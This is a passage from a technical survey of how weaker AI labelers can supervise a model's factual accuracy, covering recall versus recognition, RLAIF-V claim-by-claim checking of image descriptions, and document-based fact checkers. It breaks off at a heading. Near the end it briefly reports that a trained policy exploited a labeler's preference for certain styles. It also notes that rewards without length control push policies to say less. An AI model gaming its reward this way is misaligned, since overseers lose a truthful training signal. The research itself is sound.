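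The studies also got their false answers from different sources. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, and a model has already given its own wrong answers a substantial probability. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers and didn't test whether filtering a model's own answers would improve them. Their results show that models can recognize facts they can't state, but not that a model can use this ability to train itself.

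A third study suggests that a model's own answers do contain some usable signal. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest gave 12% more correct answers, in relative terms, than taking the model's default answer. However, the classifier needed training questions with known answers. It also ranked answers better than the models' own verdicts or output probabilities did, so a labeler that only asks a model for its verdict may miss part of what the model has stored.

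Gekhman and colleagues also found that for 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the classifier would have ranked that answer first. On these questions, even a perfect labeler would have had no correct answer to accept.

The evidence suggests that checking a fact is easier than stating it when a model has seen the fact often enough to recognize it but too seldom to recall it reliably. How many facts fall in that range depends on both the model and the subject.

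### What a weaker labeler can check from memory

On common facts, a weaker labeler will usually have a high J, but the policy makes few mistakes for it to catch. Supervision is therefore safe and adds little.

A labeler can help most with moderately familiar facts, which the policy sometimes gets wrong and the labeler can recognize. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Most models were worse at such reversed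 questions than at direct ones, but did about as well or better on them when both were multiple-choice. A labeler could therefore confirm the answer "Oasis" without being able to come up with it.

Letting the labeler reason first may allow it to check more facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored. The study measured only how well models answered questions, so the benefit to a labeler checking answers is an inference. That benefit may be small, since extra effort had little effect on GPT 5.4.

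Rare facts are much less promising, because a small labeler may have nothing stored to recognize. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those. Across all the facts, Gemma 3 27B had not stored 23%, and the 1B version had not stored 85%. A strong policy can therefore correctly state facts that a small labeler has no information about. The labeler's J on those facts will be near zero, or negative if the labeler accepts whatever sounds familiar and the truth is surprising.

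The labeler is also unlikely to flag its guesses. GPT 5.4 nano declined to answer most of the lottery questions when Davidson and colleagues asked for the numbers, but no model they tested declined to check a statement. A developer would have to give the labeler an explicit option to abstain, and would need evidence that it uses the option when it should.

Recently changed facts are difficult even when they are well known. If a labeler accepts both the former and the current holder of an office, its J for choosing between them is zero. Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a neighboring week than to reject another song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away and faded by five weeks.

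A labeler that accepts outdated answers may still catch other errors about the same fact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes naming a past office-holder from naming someone who never held the office. The labeler could accept the first error and still reject the second.

Adding a date to a question sometimes helps a model give the current answer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of state, chief executives and coaches. Without a date, the models gave the former holder a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of cases. When the researchers had established that a model had stored the newer name but favored the old one, adding a date led it to give the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. These conflicts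 made up only 4% to 10% of the cases in which the model could produce the newer name at all, and automatic methods for spotting them did little better than chance. It would be simpler to put a date in every question to the labeler than to try to detect the conflicts.

A labeler whose training ended before the change needs a current source to check against, because a date can't help it. Without one, it will tend to accept the outdated answer and reject the correct one. Its J is then negative, and training on its verdicts would push a more up-to-date policy back toward the old fact.

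## Checking image descriptions claim by claim

The labeler can check a description against the image instead of relying on memory. Long descriptions are still hard to judge, because a single paragraph may mix claims about objects, colors, positions and counts. RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues' method, makes the task easier by asking the labeler about one claim at a time.

### From description to preference pair

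In the main experiment, the policy was LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open vision-language model from 2023, and the labeler was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger model from the same family. One round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same image and prompt. Only the random seed changes, so the responses have much the same style and differ mainly in content.
2. A small language model splits each response into claims, leaving out opinions.
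3. The same small model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The labeler looks at the image and answers the question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", it rejects the claim.
5. The response's score is minus the number of rejected claims, so a response with two rejected claims scores −2.
6. Two responses with different scores form a preference pair, and the program discards ties. It keeps at most two pairs per prompt and removes pairs in which the preferred response is too short, so that the average difference in length is less than one word.
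7. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

The next round starts with new responses from the updated policy, which makes somewhat different mistakes. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. Collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight GPUs, and training took 6 hours.

Unlike GPT-4V in Silkie, the labeler contributes nothing except its verdicts, so the policy can't improve by imitating its supervisor's descriptions.

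### Why counting rejected claims works

Suppose a response contains n claims, of which k are false. A labeler with true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f rejects each true claim with probability 1 − t and each false one with probability 1 − f. The expected number of rejections is

(n − k)(1 − t) + k(1 − f) = n(1 − t) + kJ

since (1 − f) − (1 − t) = t − f = J. If two responses have the same number of claims, the term n(1 − t) cancels, which leaves

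expected difference in score = J × difference in the number of false claims

So any labeler with a positive J will, on average, give the better score to the response with fewer false claims.

Whether the labeler orders a particular pair of responses correctly depends on chance. For example, a labeler that rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a J of 0.7. If it checks two responses with ten claims each, one with a single false claim and the other with three, it will reject an average of 1.7 claims in the better response and 3.1 in the worse one. The standard deviation of the difference is about 1.44, so by the normal approximation the labeler orders the pair correctly roughly 83% of the time. An exact calculation gives 75% correct, 16% tied and 9% wrong. Tied pairs are left out of the training data, so about 89% of the pairs in it are in the right order.

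Longer responses are easier to rank. If two responses make 20 claims each, and one has two false claims while the other has six, the same labeler would rank them correctly about 92% of the time, because the expected difference doubles while the noise grows only by a factor of 1.4. This assumes the labeler's mistakes are independent. If a response invents a dining table and then describes its color and position, a labeler that wrongly sees the table will probably accept all three claims, and counting them separately won't make the ranking more accurate.

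The formula also shows why the pairs need to have similar lengths. Ten extra true claims would add one rejection to a response on average, which is more than the 0.7 that getting one claim wrong would add. Without the length control, training would reward the policy for saying less.

Scoring responses by the percentage of claims rejected worked less well than scoring them by the number rejected. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, humans agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts and 83.3% of those built from percentages. The policy trained on counts hallucinated objects in 13.3% of its descriptions, compared with 27.1% for the one trained on percentages. One likely reason is that a response can lower its percentage by adding safe, obvious claims without correcting anything. For example, a response with three rejected claims out of 20 scores better on percentage than one with two out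 of ten.

### How much splitting helps

To test the splitting step, Yu and colleagues had the same 34B model score each response as a whole instead. They also tried a smaller labeler, OmniLMM 12B, and the preference data that GPT-4V produced for Silkie. In each case they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same amount of data. The last column gives accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in AMBER, a hallucination benchmark.

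| Feedback | Human agreement with the pairs | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| 34B labeler, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| 34B labeler, whole response | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 12B labeler, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V, whole response | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

Without splitting, the 34B labeler's feedback was almost useless. With splitting, even the 12B labeler produced a better policy than GPT-4V's ratings did.

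The agreement figures include ties, because a pair counts as agreement if the human evaluator considers the response the labeler preferred at least as good as the other. If evaluators saw no difference in a third of the pairs, a coin toss would reach 67%, the same as the whole-response scores. A score of 96.7% therefore doesn't mean that the labeler found the strictly better response almost every time. The labeler in the worked example, which orders 89% of its pairs correctly, would reach about 93% if a third of the pairs were ties. The figures for the 12B and 34B labelers are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so the sample may have been as small as 30 pairs.

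In the whole-response test, the labeler was prompted to give a combined score for helpfulness and trustworthiness, whereas the claim-by-claim labeler judged only accuracy. Some of the 30-point gap in agreement may therefore come from this difference in the question rather than from splitting responses into claims. The effect on the trained policy is harder to dismiss, since its hallucination rate barely changed.

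A benchmark score also doesn't reliably predict how good a model's feedback will be. OmniLMM, the smaller labeler, answered 86.5% of the AMBER questions correctly and the 34B model 81.4%, yet the 34B model gave better feedback. AMBER's questions are fixed, while a labeler has to check whatever the policy writes.

### Why the policy's own responses make good training data

Yu and colleagues expected preference pairs to teach accuracy best when the two responses differ in little else. They tested this on prompts from RLHF-V, an earlier dataset of human corrections. A policy trained on pairs of its own responses hallucinated objects in 10.1% of descriptions, compared with 25.7% when human-corrected responses replaced the preferred ones. The corrected text was presumably more accurate, but it also differed in wording, and the policy could learn those superficial differences instead.

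Training on the original RLHF-V pairs gave a rate of 28.5%. Yu and colleagues point out that none of the responses in that dataset came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Two other models wrote about two-thirds of them and tended to hallucinate on different kinds of questions. Training a model on corrections of another model's mistakes may therefore miss its own.

However, pairs from OmniLMM's first round of training also reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. A close match between the data and the model being trained therefore seems helpful but not essential.

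Imitating a stronger model's descriptions can even do harm. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on 2,500 to 10,000 detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model. The trained model hallucinated more than before and became worse at yes-or-no questions about objects, and more data made it worse still. They argue that Qwen3-VL-8B describes small details that the older model can't see, so the older model learns to guess. RLAIF-V avoids this problem because the policy, or a similar model, always writes the preferred response.

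### Better than the labeler at describing, but not at checking

RLAIF-V's main result is that the policy ended up hallucinating less than its labeler, but the full results from the four-round experiment are more mixed.

| Measure | Policy before training | Policy after training | 34B labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object (Object HalBench) | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Responses with a hallucination, according to people (MHumanEval) | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
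| Responses with a hallucination, according to GPT-4 (MMHal-Bench) | 63.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions answered correctly (AMBER) | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| General image questions answered correctly (MMStar) | 33.3% | 35.4% | 51.6% |

The policy overtook the labeler on all three measures of writing reliability. The human evaluation is the most convincing because it covers any kind of hallucination and has the widest gap, although it includes only 146 prompts. On AMBER, which measures checking reliability, the policy improved by 3.3 points but stayed 4.6 points behind the labeler. It came closer on F1, which balances missed detections against false alarms, scoring 84.5 to the labeler's 85.4.

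This pattern makes sense because leaving out doubtful details improves a description but doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, which the policy has to answer even when it is unsure. The small improvement on AMBER may have come from the training prompts, which included questions about images as well as requests for descriptions.

Figures collected in *Decompose and Leverage Preferences from Expert Models for Improving Trustworthiness of MLLMs* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggest that describing less accounts for little of the policy's gain in accuracy. On AMBER's description task, an earlier version of the RLAIF-V model mentioned 50.7% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.8% for the untrained LLaVA 1.5. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 16.3%. However, coverage of annotated objects doesn't measure lost detail about colors or positions.

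None of these experiments shows what a strictly weaker labeler can do. The main labeler was stronger than the policy from the start, and the "smaller" labeler in the splitting test had 12 billion parameters and hallucinated in 19.4% of its own descriptions, compared with 54.5% for the policy.

### Peers and self-labeling

*MiniCPM-V* (2024), a report on models small enough to run on a phone, comes closest to testing supervision by a true peer. It applied RLAIF-V to an 8.5-billion-parameter model, again with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeler. Before this step, the model scored 64.5 on OpenCompass, an average over many image benchmarks, and the labeler scored 62.7. Their hallucination rates on Object HalBench were nearly the same, at 13.1% for the model and, in Yu and colleagues' measurements, 12.6% for the labeler.

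Training on 6,000 preference pairs lowered the policy's rate to 10.3%, and its scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. So training on a peer's verdicts made the policy slightly better than the peer on this measure. The 2.8-point gain is much smaller than the 44-point gain in the main RLAIF-V experiment, partly because the policy had fewer errors left to correct.

Self-labeling removes the difference in ability between labeler and policy. Yu and colleagues used OmniLMM 12B as both. Training reduced the policy's rate of hallucinated descriptions from 19.4% to 4.5%, and the share of its responses in which people found hallucinations from 52.7% to 35.6%. Its accuracy on AMBER rose from 86.5% to 88.0%. The trained policy was therefore better than its labeler at writing descriptions and slightly better at checking them.

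The trained model also hallucinated less than GPT-4V on Object HalBench, where GPT-4V's rate was 13.6%, and in the human evaluation, where GPT-4V's rate was 45.9%. It hallucinated more than GPT-4V on MMHal-Bench (32.3% versus 28.1%). When GPT-4 compared the two models' responses for overall helpfulness, the trained model won only 28.3% of the time. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so this comparison is mainly of historical interest.

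Self-labeling can only work if a model recognizes some of its own mistakes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5 describes a clock on a wall that has none, but correctly answers "no" when asked whether the image contains a clock. They argue that a model writing a long description tends to continue with whatever usually appears in such a scene, while a specific question directs it back to the image. Han and colleagues use this contrast between long and short answers as a training signal.

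Chen and colleagues measured the effect on 500 images. When they deleted the hallucinated objects that LLaVA 1.5 itself denied, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 49% to 36%. But they asked the model only about objects they already knew were hallucinated, so the test doesn't measure how many real objects it would also have denied.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) had LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL-8B each check the real and hallucinated objects in its own captions. The models denied 44% to 62% of their hallucinated objects. For a randomly chosen pair of one real and one hallucinated object, they gave the real one a higher probability of "yes" 90% to 95% of the time. Newer models can therefore also check their own descriptions, at least for the simple question of whether an object is present.

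Their results also expose a weakness in RLAIF-V's rule of rejecting a claim only when "no" is more likely than "yes", which amounts to a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Newer models can be extremely confident. Rejecting the 35% of objects each model was least sure about required a cutoff of 0.75 for LLaVA 1.5 but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A cutoff of 0.5 would miss many hallucinations that Qwen3-VL-8B rates as slightly less certain than real objects.

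Wang and Lai instead rank each object against others the model has already checked and reject the riskiest share. They apply this check while the model is writing and make it rewrite any passage that fails. With the model's own answers as the only signal and a target of rejecting 20%, hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions fell from 313 to 84, after correcting for words that the benchmark misreads as objects. The number of real objects fell only from 1,212 to 1,165. They didn't use the verdicts for training, but a labeler in RLAIF-V could rank claims the same way.

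### Choosing among its own responses

After DPO training, the policy can also serve as a judge of whole responses. For each word or word fragment in a response, one can compare the probability that the trained model gives it with the probability that the original model gives it. If training has made the response more likely, it probably resembles the responses that the labeler preferred. The score is

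score = (β/T) × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

where T is the length of the response and β is a constant from DPO. Dividing by T matters because the raw score favors short responses. When Yu and colleagues used the trained 12B model to choose the best of 64 responses by LLaVA 1.5 7B, the raw score picked responses that were 7.7 words shorter than average, while the corrected score picked ones that were 3.9 words longer.

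When the trained 7B policy chose the best of 32 of its own responses, its rate of hallucinated descriptions fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. The self-labeled 12B model chose from 16 responses. Its rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%, but people found hallucinations in 29.5% of its chosen responses, compared with 35.6% of single responses.

This selection needs no labeler, but it requires many responses for each answer. It also qualifies the finding that the 7B policy was worse than its labeler at checking. The policy still did worse than the labeler on yes-or-no questions, but it had learned to rank its own responses well enough to improve on them.

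### Narrow specialists as labelers

A set of specialized programs can do the labeling instead of a single general model. Cao and colleagues used such a set, with about 4 billion parameters in total, to build a preference dataset called DGPref. A language model first extracts five kinds of claims from a description. An object detector then checks whether each object exists, and a text-recognition program checks any quoted writing. A small question-answering model judges general attributes and relations, while simple rules use the detector's output to check positions, sizes and counts. If the detector can't find an object, the system skips further questions about it.

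Training on 52,000 preference pairs reduced the rate of hallucinated descriptions from 36.0% to 8.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 54.7% to 10.3% for LLaVA 1.5. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. Four researchers compared responses to 30 prompts from before and after training, and judged that the trained model made fewer errors 82% of the time.

This is weak supervision in the sense that the specialists are smaller than the policy, and a detector can't write a description at all. But each specialist may well be better than the policy at its own narrow task, so the experiment mainly shows that a developer can combine very limited models into a useful labeler.

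Cao and colleagues also varied the quality of the checks while training Qwen-VL-Chat.

| Checks used for training | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | Annotated objects mentioned (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.0% | 43% | 53.2% |
| All five kinds | 8.0% | 34% | 54.0% |
| Objects only | 8.7% | 45% | 53.9% |
| Objects only, more lenient detector | 15.0% | 49% | 53.1% |
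| Objects only, human annotations | 1.7% | 55% | 46.1% |

Making the detector more lenient, so that it accepted more objects that weren't there, nearly doubled the rate of hallucinated descriptions. On the benchmark about objects, checking only objects worked almost as well as checking everything, but it brought no improvement on MMHal-Bench, which also asks about attributes, counts and relations. Policies evidently improve mainly on the kinds of claims that the labeler checks.

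The last row is the most surprising, because human annotations of objects should be better than any detector. They produced the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which relies on similar annotations, but on MMHal-Bench the policy became considerably worse than before training and mentioned fewer objects. The annotations covered only 80 categories and missed some objects in the images, so training penalized correct descriptions. A labeler that makes few errors on its own list of objects can still have a poor true acceptance rate on everything else.

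The specialists' own errors were mostly in general attributes and relations, which the system checked with questions built from fixed templates. In a review of 30 examples, the most common mistake in splitting descriptions into claims was extracting something that wasn't a proper claim, such as treating the word "other" as an object. Less than 10% of the claims worth checking were missed. Splitting is harder in written text, where a claim can lose its meaning without the sentences around it.

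More recent designs try to make the verdicts more reliable or reduce the computation they require. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) has two models check every object, attribute and relation, and treats a claim as ambiguous if they disagree. If each model accepted 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones (J = 0.5), and their errors were independent, J would be about 0.79 on the claims where they agree. The gain would be much smaller if the models made the same mistakes. *OmniHallu* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations, uses a 7-billion-parameter checker that can abstain, and uses slower specialists when it does.

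### Results on newer models

*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) used RLAIF-V on a newer model with 8.7 billion parameters and extended the method to video. The finished model hallucinated objects in 9.3% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 17.0% for the 72B version. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLAIF-V. But the larger Qwen model hallucinated more than the smaller one, which is another reason not to assume that a larger labeler is more reliable.

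In a more direct test on a recent model, *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a considerably different method. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on about 29,000 images. A separate judging model compared each new caption with a reference caption and checked any contradictions or omissions against the image. In the first run, the reference captions came from Qwen3-VL-8B before this training. In the second, they came from the model trained in the first run, and training started again from the original model.

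The judge uses the reference to decide where to look. Suppose an image contains 50 facts that a caption could get right or wrong, the reference mentions 20 of them, and the policy makes three errors at random. The chance that at least one error contradicts the reference is 79%, or 50% if the reference mentions only 10 facts. With a poorer reference, the judge catches fewer errors, but a caption without errors still has the best expected score. This resembles the "rate, not fate" argument and has a similar weakness. When the policy and the reference come from the same model, their errors are unlikely to be random, and the reference may omit or misstate exactly the facts that the policy gets wrong.

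On CapMAS, a benchmark that scores the factual accuracy of detailed captions, the policy's score rose from 76.3 to 81.5 after the first run and 86.4 after the second. GPT-5.4 scored 82.0. On another benchmark, DecapBench, the policy's precision rose from 82.7 to 87.8 after the first run, then fell to 86.4 after the second.

In a human evaluation on 500 images, the judge's rewards agreed with the human rankings on which of two captions was better only 61.1% of the time, even with ties counted as agreement. Those captions came from five different models, so the judge may have been better at comparing the policy's own captions. If it wasn't, a fairly noisy signal produced a large improvement.

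Lu, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the judge's input. When the judge saw the image but no reference caption, training didn't improve factual accuracy (76.3). When it saw the reference but not the image, accuracy still rose to 81.4, almost the same as with both. They conclude that the reference is needed to direct the judge to particular facts. But the second result suggests that most of the gain came from comparing the policy's captions with the reference captions, and very little from checking them against the image.

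## Checking text claims against documents and search results

A labeler can check a written claim against a document or search results by finding the relevant passage and deciding whether the claim follows from it. This relies more on reading than on recall, so a small model that has the evidence may be able to correct a larger one that doesn't.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had Llama-2 models write biographies of 183 people to measure how far a source can make up for a model's smaller size. Without a source, the 7-billion-parameter model got 39.1% of its claims right and the 70-billion-parameter model got 53.1%. When given passages from Wikipedia, the smaller model got 55.4% right.

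However, a strong model can still make mistakes for a checker to catch even when it has read the source document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize a supplied document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### One biography, step by step

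Suppose a policy writes this about an invented chemist: "Elena Marsh was born in Leeds in 1931. She trained as a chemist and joined Calder Dyes in 1955. Two years later, she won its research medal." A typical pipeline handles the text as follows:

1. *Extraction.* A model splits the text into five claims, covering Marsh's birthplace, birth year, training, job and medal.
2. *Making each claim stand alone.* Nobody could check "she won its research medal two years later" in isolation, so the model rewrites it as "Elena Marsh won the Calder Dyes research medal in 1957".
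3. *Retrieval.* A search program looks for passages about each claim. It finds an obituary that mentions Leeds and a chemistry degree, and a company history that has Marsh joining in 1953 and winning the medal in 1957. No passage gives a birth year.
4. *Judging.* The labeler reads each claim beside the passages. It accepts the birthplace, the training and the medal. It rejects the joining date, which the company history contradicts, and the birth year, which nothing supports.
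5. *Aggregation.* The labeler accepted three claims out of five, so the biography's precision is 60%.

If Marsh was born in 1931, the correct figure is 80%. Most pipelines give unsupported true claims the same verdict as false ones.

Two systems established this approach. FActScore (2023) extracts and checks the facts in biographies. SAFE (2024) also handles other subjects, searches the web, and adds the rewriting step and a check that each claim is relevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and reads the surrounding sentences as it does so, which removes the need for separate rewriting. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes all three.

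VeriScore also measures how much a response contains. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, a typical number of claims, and capped at 1. With K set to 20, the Marsh biography has a recall of 3/20, or 0.15. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.24 here. A short answer therefore scores badly even if most of it is right.

### How small checkers compare with large ones

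MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at deciding whether a document supports a claim. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark whose test set contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a score of 80% means a J of 0.6.

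Hobbs and Hinson collected the leading scores in November 2026 and added their own system, GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three commercial models.

| Checker | Parameters | Average of 11 datasets | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% | 67.8% | 60.1% |
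| GauntletScore | three models | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |

The 9-billion-parameter checker is within two points of the best, and differences of a point or less may be chance.

Hobbs and Hinson also compared a general-purpose frontier model with two fast, inexpensive checkers on a sample of 2,992 claims. The frontier model scored 79.6% and the inexpensive checkers 78.7% and 77.8%. Their errors differed more, with the inexpensive checkers accepting about 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, compared with 80% and 21% for the frontier model. The comparison gives no sign that a document checker needs to be a frontier model, though Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and tried only one prompt per model.

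A small model apparently needs training to check claims well. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested general models on the same 11 datasets without giving them examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.5 and 50.3 on two sets of news summaries, compared with 79.1 and 81.2 for OpenAI's o1. Developers of small checkers have therefore worked on training data. For *InFi-Check* (2026), several models wrote claims from news and encyclopedia articles, with each claim linked to the sentences that support it. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a small checker writes brief reasoning before answering yes or no.

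Checkers of every size do poorly on some claims. All the leading systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, which corresponds to a J of only 0.2. On the news summaries, the two inexpensive checkers accepted at least 97% of supported claims but caught only 33% and 37% of unsupported ones. These summaries tend to be mostly right with one wrong detail, which is easy to miss when judging several sentences at once. GauntletScore caught 58%, partly because it reads one sentence at a time, but the dataset contains only 57 unsupported claims.

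Low scores may also reflect uncertain labels. When two of the researchers in Amatya and colleagues' study independently judged the same 300 claims against search results, they agreed on only 78%. If human labelers disagree that often, some of the errors counted against a checker will be due to wrong or debatable labels in the benchmark.

### Training on document-based verdicts

The first training experiments used these checks to build preference pairs. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scored each response by its consistency with reference texts and preferred the higher-scoring response in each pair. Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to Llama-2 70B, using much smaller models to label its responses. One 7-billion-parameter model split each response into claims, and another checked each claim against ten Wikipedia passages. They then used DPO to train Llama-2 70B on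 3,315 pairs of its own responses, where the preferred response was the one with the larger share of accepted claims.

Later work moved to reinforcement learning with stronger labelers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B using labels from Llama-3.3-70B with Google results. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B using labels from Qwen3-32B with stored web pages. The table compares the policies before and after training. The middle row averages six benchmarks, and the other rows cover biographies.

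| Experiment | Labeler smaller than policy? | Precision | Supported claims per response | Unsupported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes (7B and 70B) | 44.7% → 47.1% | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | No (70B and 8B) | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | No (32B and 8B) | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

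Only the first experiment used a smaller labeler, and its gain on biographies was modest. The same policy improved more on a set of general factual instructions, from 38.6% to 48.2%. Supported claims per response rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5, while unsupported claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0.

The 7B labeler was smaller than its policy, but it detected errors at least as well as a checker built from the 70B model when both read the same passages. Lin and colleagues ranked responses by the number of errors each checker detected. The 7B checker's ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with human annotations, compared with 0.31 for the 70B checker. Both correlations are low, so the policy improved even though its training signal was fairly noisy.

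Amatya and colleagues later rebuilt this experiment, using substitutes for some unreleased parts. The complete method, which also trains for helpfulness, scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than standard training, compared with 5.6 points higher in the original. The rebuilt experiment did not reproduce the original finding that improving accuracy did not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred the new model to the standard one 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original.

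The policy trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ended with higher precision than DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the same benchmarks. They didn't report how accurate the 70B labeler's own writing is, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy became more accurate than the model that supervised it.

The policy trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues mainly learned to leave out what it didn't know. After training, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed (20.2% before training and 20.6% after), so it hadn't learned new facts from the labeler.

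A copy of the model being supervised can also do the checking. *MARCH* (2026) trains one model to answer from retrieved documents, propose claims for checking and check them. The trained model reportedly outperforms strong baselines. The checker has no extra knowledge, so any advantage it has must come from the documents and the narrower task.

The evidence seems to help when the labeler reads it, but not when the model being trained imitates text written from it. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to prefer biographies written with Wikipedia passages over its own unaided ones. Its precision fell to 23.5%, whereas training on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, gave 41.6%. As with the detailed image captions that harmed LLaVA, the model probably learned to state the kinds of facts it didn't have.

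These results don't transfer easily to new settings. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods and found no substantial gain in factual accuracy on a common set of tests. Their run of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used only 11% of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against the full version. A released model from another method, FactAlign, did improve on its starting model. Unsupported claims per response fell from 14.7 to 12.0, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

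### What splitting gets wrong

Splitting a response into claims can remove the context needed to understand them. SAFE addresses this by rewriting the claims, and VeriScore does so by reading nearby sentences. *EAVer* (2026) goes further by training one model to group related claims, search for evidence and reuse it across the whole response.

Extraction still introduces errors. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 extracted items were not claims. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

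Adding steps to the checking process can make results worse. When Lin and colleagues added a classifier to skip sentences that needed no checking, such as "Of course", the trained policy's precision on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, apparently because the classifier made too many mistakes. Splitting sentences into single claims did help in their tests. When they checked whole sentences instead, the labeler's correlation with human annotations fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

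Chen, Asai and colleagues used a labeler that reads the whole response beside the retrieved passages, without first extracting claims, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a VeriScore reward, using Qwen3-32B as the labeler for both. The whole-response check left fewer unsupported claims in biographies (45.8% compared with 51.7%) and ran two to four times faster. The policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the whole-response check and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward.

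Both parts of the design seem to matter. A VeriScore reward converted to 0 or 1 still reduced helpfulness, and when the labeler rated whole responses from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the labeler's preference for certain styles. However, a whole-response verdict penalizes correct sentences along with the wrong one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this in preference training by labeling each sentence, so that the policy learns only from the correct facts in preferred responses and the errors in rejected ones.

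Splitting a response into separate claims also can't detect true claims that mislead in combination. Suppose the policy writes, "Marsh took over the laboratory in 1970. The following year, the company recalled its best-selling dye." If both events happened but the laboratory had nothing to do with the recall, a claim-by-claim labeler will accept both sentences. A labeler that reads the whole passage is more likely to notice the implied link, but if it penalizes only contradictions, it probably won't flag the passage unless a document gives the real cause. None of these training experiments measured this kind of error.

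### Padding and omission

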